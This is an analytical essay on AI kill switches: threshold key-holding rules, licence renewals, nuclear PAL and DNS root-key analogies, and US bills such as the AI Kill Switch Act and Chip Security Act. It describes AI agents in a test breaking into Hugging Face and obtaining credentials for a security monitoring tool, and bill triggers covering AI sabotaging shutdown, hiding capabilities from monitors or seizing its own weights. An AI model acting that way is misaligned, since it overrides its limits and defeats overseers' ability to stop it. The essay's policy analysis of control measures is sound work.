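In a permission-based system where *k* of *n* holders must sign each licence renewal, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can stop the machines by refusing to sign. That means three holders under a 5-of-7 rule, but only one under a 7-of-7 rule, even though the latter sounds like the most cautious arrangement.

Unreachable key holders leave machines running under a broadcast switch, but stop them under a licence system. If four of seven holders must approve each licence renewal, it has a 0.3 percent chance of failing. With only one attempt per renewal, the chance of an accidental shutdown within a year would be 3 percent for monthly renewals and 63 percent for daily ones. Requiring only two of the seven would reduce the yearly risk with daily renewals to 0.2 percent, but two compromised holders could then keep an escaped AI system's chips running.

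Aarne and Petrie suggest letting any one of several major states sign a chip's licence. A chip would then stop only if all of those states refused to sign, which protects well against a hostile shutdown. However, one government could also protect a dangerous project inside its borders by continuing to sign.

They see a different danger in agreements, such as those they propose for FlexHEG chips, in which every major state must approve regular updates to the rules. A state that had secretly freed its own chips from the controls could refuse to sign an update and so disable everyone else's. They suggest letting some fraction of the states extend the old rules. If one signature is enough, a state could agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If two of three states must sign, two could threaten to refuse unless the third made concessions.

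Aarne and Petrie also discuss giving states different numbers of votes. A major state that wanted to be able to block the others would need at least *n* − *k* + 1 votes. Aarne and Petrie put the minimum at *n* − *k*, but that would leave the others with exactly *k* votes, which is enough to act.

The same arithmetic applies to Hedderich's proposal to stop an encrypted AI system by destroying shares of its key. If the key needs *m* of *n* shares, destroying *n* − *m* + 1 makes it useless. In the extreme version, every person on Earth gets a share, and anybody who dislikes what the AI is doing can end it by deleting theirs. But if each of eight billion people had a one-in-a-million chance of losing their share in a given year, people would lose almost one share an hour, and the AI would rarely last a day. Refusing to renew a licence is also easier to correct than destroying shares, because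 the holders can change their minds. Destroyed shares can't be recovered unless somebody kept copies, in which case the AI hasn't really lost its key.

### The codes on nuclear weapons

Permissive action links (PALs) are locks inside nuclear weapons that prevent their use without a code. They are the best-known example of keeping a weapon in one place and the authority to use it in another. *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) explains that the United States introduced them mainly because its weapons were in allied countries, where allies or an invading army might have seized them. PALs also kept a desperate junior officer from firing without permission. A PAL is more like a licence than a kill switch, because the weapon stays locked if the code is lost.

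The best-known story about these codes concerns a different lock, the one for enabling Minuteman missiles. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that its code was eight zeros until 1977 and that every crew knew it. The US Air Force told Congress that such a code had "never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman. Blair (2015) replied with the 1973 technical manual, according to which the code switches "will be set at 00000000" under normal conditions. The launch checklist had no step for entering any other code.

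The manual is strong evidence that the switches were set to zero. The Air Force's statement may still be true in a narrow sense, because no crew ever launched a Minuteman in war. Bellovin objects to the terminology, because the panel controlled the missile, whereas a PAL is part of the warhead. The zeros did not surprise him, because the Pentagon was very worried that a malfunction would prevent it from using its weapons.

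Blair writes that in 1977 Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, removed the code from the launch centres and arranged for higher authority to send it with a launch order. It did this so that one member of each two-person crew could sleep on duty. Blair adds that crews had already been sleeping on duty for years, in breach of the rule that two people must watch each other. In practice, a 2-of-2 rule had become a 1-of-1 rule protected by a code everybody knew. The holders of a kill switch could undermine their own rule in the same way, for example by leaving their shares in one office so that a colleague can cover for them when they are on holiday.

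Air Force Global Strike Command says that the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command now provide the enabling and launch codes for the Minuteman III missile, and that the two crew members must also cast a "launch vote".

### The internet's root key

The domain name system has its own master key, which protects people from forged internet addresses. *Inside the Room*, from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the system, explains that the master key signs a second key, which signs the records at the top of the system. Anyone who stole the master key could help send users to malicious sites without their noticing.

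BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes* describes the rules. Activating the key normally takes the credentials of three of seven "Crypto Officers", independent experts from around the world. Recovering certain backup material takes five of seven other people. Still others control the safes and the equipment, so no one can sign something alone. With the probabilities used above, the 3-of-7 rule would have a 0.4 percent chance of misuse and a 0.02 percent chance of failure, before counting the protection the safes add.

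The Crypto Officers usually meet four times a year, according to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, and each time they approve the working keys for a three-month period. External auditors attend, along with staff from ICANN and from Verisign, which prepares those keys. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) says one purpose of the ceremony is to let everybody witness the process. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides a recording of the live broadcast from 12 August in El Segundo, California, where participants also destroyed two old devices that had stored keys.

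People deviate from even a detailed script. One Crypto Officer writes in LACNIC's *DNS root key signing* that a ceremony in 2025 was the first in two years without an exception to the script. The ceremonies happen every few months, so the staff can learn from such exceptions. The holders of a broadcast kill switch would need regular drills to get the same practice.

The ceremony is a good model for creating a kill switch's keys and replacing their holders, but a poor one for triggering the switch. Verisign sends the keys for signature a month or two in advance, but the break-in at Hugging Face lasted only about two days. Holders who had to fly to California might arrive too late. Letting them sign remotely would be faster, but would give up the guarded room and the witnesses.

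The root key can also be replaced. A new one is due to replace it in October 2026, and the same Crypto Officer urged network operators in 2025 to check that their systems had it. Operators can still install the new key on a system that missed the change, which would be impossible if the key were hardwired into a chip.

### Kill switches in exported weapons

In 2014, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain argued for remote switches in military equipment in Scientific American's *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*. The insurgent group ISIS had just captured enough American equipment in Mosul to supply three Iraqi divisions, and the United States was bombing its own former weapons. Zittrain proposed three possible key holders:

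- The country that received the weapons, which in this case would have let Iraq disable what it had lost.
- The country that supplied them, which would turn weapons into a service that the supplier could end.
- The UN Security Council, which would have to vote to use the switch.

He also suggested weapons that expire unless a satellite sends a renewal signal. He admitted that some buyers would go elsewhere, and that governments might export more weapons if they believed they could switch them off later. If the switches then proved easy to bypass, the world would be worse off.

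In *Kill Switches for Weapons*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2014) only summarised Zittrain's proposal in a sentence, though people sometimes present him as an opponent of it. The objections came from his readers. One asked which country would buy weapons that the United States could disarm whenever it wanted. Another argued that anyone with enough time alone with a weapon could remove the switch, so the switch would work only once, as a surprise. A third pointed out that missiles are stored for twenty years with their electronics off, so nothing would power the clock needed for an expiry date.

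Schneier's own objections are older and concern consumer devices. Microsoft had applied for a patent on devices that would obey broadcast orders, for example to stop filming in a museum. Schneier (2008), in *I've Seen the Future, and It Has a Kill Switch*, replied that this would require "a nearly flawless hierarchical system of authority". He asked who would have the right to limit other people's devices, whether owners could override the orders, and what would prevent abuse, such as burglars switching off security cameras or the police stopping people from filming police violence.

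In the same essay, Schneier wrote that such controls are comparatively easy in closed, specialised systems, and gave military hardware as an example. His argument is therefore a weak objection to Zittrain's proposal but a strong one to a switch in every computer, where many manufacturers, owners and agencies would need different levels of authority. AI accelerators in large data centres fall in between, because they have few manufacturers and known buyers, but civilians all over the world depend on them.

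Zittrain's Security Council option would make abuse difficult, because any of the five permanent members could veto a shutdown. But a permanent member could also veto a shutdown meant to stop an AI system that had escaped from a company in its own country, and it probably would if it feared losing its lead.

### Abuse and how to limit it

The easiest abuse to imagine is using the switch against a rival state. Aarne and Petrie warn that a group with enough votes could slow down a type of chip used mainly by one country, perhaps to force that country to share its technology. Even an unused switch would give its holders leverage, since a government that depended on foreign-controlled chips would hesitate to oppose whoever controlled them.

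Governments could also use the switch against their own citizens. Macleod, in *Kill switches killed by their target*, notes that governments already shut down internet access during civil unrest. Egypt did so for several days in 2011. A switch in every phone and laptop would go further, because it would also stop people from reading their own files or showing a video to someone beside them. Aarne and Petrie would therefore allow such controls only in specialised AI chips and never in personal devices. They also suggest that chips in small, poorly connected groups could always keep working, as a kind of bill of rights. This would protect individuals, but an AI system could also keep running on those chips.

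A less dramatic risk is that the grounds for using the switch gradually expand. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would let authorities refuse a licence when a chip moves to a prohibited country, when it has links to a disallowed actor, or when new export rules apply. These policies may be legitimate, but none of them responds to an emergency. A law could limit the switch to escaped AI systems, and Aarne and Petrie suggest safeguards of this kind, in national laws or constitutions, for their own scheme. But a later government could change the law and use the switch for other purposes without changing the chips.

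Narrow commands reduce the harm to bystanders. In a 2011 US operation, an internet organisation supervised by law enforcement planned to take over the servers that controlled the Coreflood botnet and send infected computers a "stop" command. The command was meant to stop the criminals' program and leave the computers running. Schneier, in *Hijacking the Coreflood Botnet*, still saw risks and quoted a critic who doubted that anyone could be sure what code all the machines were running.

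But narrow commands make some abuses more attractive. A government that could stop a rival's chips without stopping its own data centres would have less reason to hold back. One compromise would be to require more signatures for a command that targets a single country than for one that targets a chip model used everywhere.

A public log would help people detect abuse. The holders could publish every command, who approved it and on what evidence, with a short delay for details that would help an attacker. A chip that receives only broadcasts can't check the log, but it could require an extra signature from the log's operator as proof that the command was logged. The operator would then be another key holder and could block a justified command.

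Delays work best for destruction, since the chip can lock first and then destroy itself a week later unless enough holders cancel the order. A delay before locking is harder to justify, because the AI system could use the time to copy itself.

Compensating owners for a false firing would give them less reason to remove the switch. If renting an accelerator costs $3 an hour, a day's outage at a data centre with 100,000 of them would cost about $7 million, which a fund paid for by chip makers could cover. No fund could cover the loss of half the world's computers for a week. Key holders should not have to pay unless they acted dishonestly, because people who risked personal ruin would hesitate to fire even when they should.

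## Laws and disputes over mandated kill switches

No government appears to have ordered a broadcast kill switch, so none has had to choose who would hold the keys. In the United States, the bills that use the term "kill switch" would require AI companies to keep the ability to stop their own models. A separate bill would make exported AI chips easier to trace.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House on 23 July, soon after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The Secretary of Homeland Security would administer it through the cybersecurity agency CISA, which would have to write detailed rules within 90 days and revise them every year.

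The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. At $3 an hour per accelerator, $100 million would rent 10,000 accelerators for about four and a half months. The duties would apply to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses.

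A new company with no revenue the year before could therefore sell a very powerful model for months before the bill applied to it. Models with published weights are another gap, since the company that released the weights can't switch off a copy on somebody else's computer. CISA could change the definitions by rule, and would have to consider how companies release their weights when it did.

A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. CISA would also have to consider requiring graduated measures that match the severity of the risk. The milder ones include slowing the model, giving it less computing power and disabling one of its capabilities. The company might also have to move services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version.

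The bill doesn't require companies to test these abilities, although CISA's rules might. It also excuses a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. A company could therefore discover during an emergency that its switch doesn't work, and perhaps avoid a fine by repairing it within 30 days.

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Any of these would count, if it happened outside structured testing:

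- Somebody or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- The system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

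The fourth trigger is very broad because it has no minimum level of harm. A programming agent that cheats on a customer's tests instead of fixing the program is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. The main protection against overreaction is that an order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. However, a narrower trigger could make the power useless, because the Secretary can act only on an incident that has already happened. The bill therefore has to count some incidents that come before serious harm.

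The company would carry out the order itself. The bill would not give Homeland Security direct access to developers' servers or create a universal switch under government control, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then verify compliance, for instance by inspecting the site.

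This arrangement suits a model that runs on its developer's servers, but it would do nothing about copies that had escaped to other machines.

A company could petition the Secretary within 48 hours to reconsider an order. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and a petition not decided by then would count as denied. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

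The petition would not suspend the order, so a mistaken shutdown could last at least a week. A week's shutdown would cost about $10 million for a company that earned $500 million a year from the system, and nearly $1 billion for one that earned $50 billion. But automatically suspending the order would be worse in a real emergency, because an AI system could do a great deal of harm in a week. A fast hearing before a judge would be a better safeguard. Federal appeals courts can ordinarily pause an agency's order while they review it, but the bill sets no deadline for the court.

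The maximum fine is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that earned more than $7.3 billion a year from a system would lose more each day by shutting it down than by paying the higher fine. But Homeland Security could ask the Attorney General to sue, and a company that defied a court order would face much more serious consequences.

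### Would it cover a model under test?

The sponsors say in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that the bill addresses the problems behind the Hugging Face incident. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) questions whether the bill would have applied to that incident. OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test, and some used a model the company had not released.

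Homeland Security could argue that the agents had left the test once they reached the public internet, because the bill's definition of red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it) requires a controlled environment. But the bill also exempts "other structured testing" without defining it.

The bill also may not cover unreleased models. A covered company must offer "such technology" to outsiders and earn money from it. If that phrase applies to each model separately, a company could use its most powerful model internally for a year without having to be able to stop it. Congress could fix this by covering every sufficiently expensive model at a company that meets the revenue threshold, and by ending the testing exemption as soon as a system affects a computer outside the test. Even with these changes, an order would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, because nobody yet knew whose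 agents were involved.

### Arguments over the bill

Lieu and Moran argue that no current US requirement guarantees that developers can intervene when their models behave dangerously. They also object to the way the government stopped two Anthropic models in June 2026. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had learned that Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

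That episode supports the sponsors' complaint that the government had to use a law designed for something else. It also shows that the government can already make a company withdraw a hosted model, and that at least one company had a working way to withdraw one.

The sponsors cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86 percent of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. Few people would oppose an off switch in the abstract, so the poll is weak evidence of how they would react when a service they relied on stopped. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compares the switch to a car's brakes, which let people drive faster. He expects companies that can stop their agents to win customers for riskier work. If he is right, companies have a commercial reason to build the switch without a law. A legal duty would help most with catastrophes whose harm would fall mostly on other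 people, because companies have less reason to prepare for those.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues against the bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He says the Hugging Face incident mostly involved a system that did what it had been directed to do, which is the weaker of his two arguments because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. He also doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion, a strong point given how late the source of the attack became known.

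Thierer also expects companies to do only the legal minimum instead of competing on safety. This could happen, but the minimum would still be an improvement for any company that now has no reliable way to stop its model. His comparison with drones is less convincing, because he blames years of approvals and paperwork for holding back the US drone industry, and this bill would not require companies to get approval before releasing a model. He is right that US law does not govern Chinese systems. The bill would therefore leave Americans exposed to a foreign model that escaped, while adding some costs for US companies.

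His most serious objection is that officials might abuse the power to shut down a communications technology, and that this power could conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. The bill requires the Secretary to report each order to Congress, but not to get a judge's approval first. It also exempts from public disclosure the nonpublic information that companies submit, so outsiders might struggle to check whether there had been an emergency.

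In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. Otherwise, supporters would have to reintroduce it. PolicyRisk, a tracking site, lists ten cosponsors who joined in September and October, only one of them a Republican. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, and Lieu will hold the fourth-ranking post among House Democrats, so the bill may have a better chance then. But in early December the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could get into a final AI law.

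A Senate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, would also require a kill switch but let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September its sponsor, the Republican John Kennedy, tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Rand Paul blocked it and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The cost and revenue thresholds in the House bill would exempt most such products, but a medical tool that ran on a covered model would still stop working if the model were shut down, unless it had a backup.

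### Tracking chips under the Chip Security Act

Neither kill switch bill requires anything inside a chip. The *Chip Security Act*, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in the House in May 2025, comes closer to doing so. As introduced, it would have required AI chips to have a way to verify their location before they could be exported, to make smuggling to China easier to detect.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a server. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip can be at most about 500 kilometres from the server. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away. To make a chip in Shanghai seem to be in Singapore, the smuggler would have to extract its secret key and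 reply from a machine in Singapore.

The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, has used this distinction to answer critics who treat the bill as a mandate for kill switches, pointing out that location verification can't disable a chip. This is correct, because the chip only responds to a server's query and keeps working whatever the result. An exporter or the US government could respond to a suspicious result by refusing further sales, but the smuggled chip would keep running.

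The 2025 bill would not create a kill switch, but it could make one easier to add later, so buyers still have some reason to worry. The bill would also require the Commerce Department to study further mechanisms, including ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips, which could include disabling them. A chip that can prove its identity and install signed firmware already has much of what a permission-based off-switch needs.

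The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that carrying it out would cost about $12 million by 2031, if Congress provided the money. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November the Senate had added the Act and two other bills on chip exports to its version of the annual defence bill. Tiahrt (2026) opposed such additions in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, arguing that they would harm the AI chip industry.

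Unnamed sources in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* said that the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed agreed on 3 December to include all three bills in the final defence package. The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a mechanism for tracking location or monitoring inventory in advanced AI chips sent abroad. Inventory monitoring might not need new circuitry. Congress had not released the package by 4 December, and both chambers still had to pass it. They will probably do so, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

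### Nvidia and the Clipper chip

In August 2025, Nvidia published a blog post in which its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors (hidden ways around a system's protections) and should not have them. His main argument was that a built-in switch would be a single point of failure, because anyone who learned to operate it could attack every chip that contained it, and buyers could not remove it. He didn't object to features like remote wiping on phones, because they are optional and the owner controls them.

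Reber's argument is strong against a switch with one key, and the Stryker attack shows what an intruder can do with a genuine remote wipe command. Splitting the key among several holders makes theft harder but does not help if every chip has the same design flaw. However, Reber compared a chip that has a kill switch with one that doesn't need one. Advocates of a last-resort switch would say he left out the danger of an AI system that nobody can stop.

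Nvidia also had a commercial interest, because it wanted to sell chips in China, where officials had questioned it about remote shutdown only days earlier. A tracking rule would add to its costs and could drive away customers. Eastland notes that an industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Yet Nvidia, under pressure over smuggling, later decided to require cloud companies abroad to use its own Fleet Intelligence software. This is a reason to be sceptical when the company says that a milder control can't work, though it doesn't refute Reber's case against kill switches.

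Reber's historical example was the Clipper chip, which the US government announced in 1993. The chip would encrypt telephone calls but let the police listen in with a warrant. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of it. With every call, the chip sent a block of data that investigators with both halves could use to recover that call's key. The receiving chip would decrypt the call only if the block passed a check.

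In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that the Clipper chip's check was too weak. The check was only 16 bits long, so a random block had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could generate random blocks until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average with the equipment Blaze tested. The call would then be encrypted, but the police could not recover its key. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government soon gave up on the chip.

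Clipper supports Reber's warning about putting a mistake into finished hardware, but it is weak evidence about the risk of false firing. The flaw Blaze found let users escape the government's access but did not let an outsider take it over. The equivalent for a kill switch would be a flaw that let an AI system ignore the command. A kill code would also be easier to protect than Clipper's keys, which the police would have used in ordinary investigations. Clipper's commercial problem is a closer parallel. Customers had little reason to buy a phone to which the US government held a key, and foreign customers had even less.

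### What China asked about the H20

Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful AI accelerator, to comply with US limits on exports to China. On 31 July 2025, shortly after Washington agreed to let sales resume, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain whether the chip had backdoors. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking in exported chips and claimed American AI experts had said that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had any such feature, and the regulator published no evidence that the H20 did.

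A proposed tracking rule made the H20 harder to sell before the US Congress had passed any such rule. But the Chinese government also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and may have used the security concern partly as a pretext.

Suspicion of kill switches has not ended US chip sales to China either. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped by then. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion selling less advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026, so some buyers evidently accept a suspected switch when they need the computing power.

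If the US government openly controlled such a switch, China could ban the chips, demand some of the keys, or require a second switch under Chinese control. Two switches under rival governments would roughly double the opportunities for false firing.

### OpenAI's call for switches in hardware

In September 2025 Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, told an industry conference in California that AI safety features needed to be in the hardware and should include kill switches. He reasoned that most safety work is in software and assumes that people can cut the power to the hardware. He considered AI models devious enough to justify making sure of this, though he didn't claim that people couldn't do it.

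Ho was talking about clusters of AI chips in data centres, not a signal that would stop everybody's computers. His idea conflicts with Reber's less than it first appears to, because Reber objected to switches outside the buyer's control, and a company that installs a switch in its own data centre keeps control of it.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, which supports Ho's concern. A hardware switch that didn't depend on the compromised network would have given staff another way to stop the agents, but it wouldn't have warned staff any earlier.

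### Laws already in force

California's requirement for phone locks is the nearest thing in current law to a mandatory kill switch. The lock must survive a factory reset, but the owner must be able to reverse the lock and can also opt out of it. A government agency generally needs a court order to use the lock to interrupt someone's service.

One law requires millions of small computers to have a remote disabling feature, but it gives control to each owner. No law in force appears to require computers in general to shut down on command from a government or manufacturer, or to contain a circuit that destroys them. Nobody keeps a complete register of such laws, so a narrow rule for some kind of equipment may exist.

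Laws on AI systems deal with the operator's ability to stop them. The European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to halt it with a stop button or similar procedure. California's legislature went further in 2024 by passing SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down fully, and operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run such a model.

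Governments have much broader emergency powers over communications. In the United States, section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take over radio stations after proclaiming a war, a threat of war or another national emergency. The power applies to wired networks only during a war or threat of war. The government must compensate the owners.

These powers would help a key holder who needed transmitters, since the president could take over radio stations to broadcast a kill command. The powers concern stations and networks, but it is disputed whether they extend to shutting down the modern internet. In 2010 three senators proposed new emergency powers over critical networks, which opponents called an "internet kill switch". Reason notes that supporters abandoned the proposal partly because of fears that it would threaten free speech and create a single point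 of failure.

Other countries have used such powers far more often. Indian officials can order telephone and internet companies to suspend service in an area during a public emergency, and have done so hundreds of times. In 2020 India's Supreme Court ruled that the government could not suspend the internet indefinitely and had to publish its orders so that people could challenge them. In the United Kingdom, a minister can have the communications regulator suspend a network or service to protect public safety or national security.

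In all three countries, network operators would carry out the order, and disconnected computers would keep running. But if AI accelerators needed regularly renewed licences to run, an official who shut down a network for long enough would also stop the accelerators, even if the law gave that official no power over computing.
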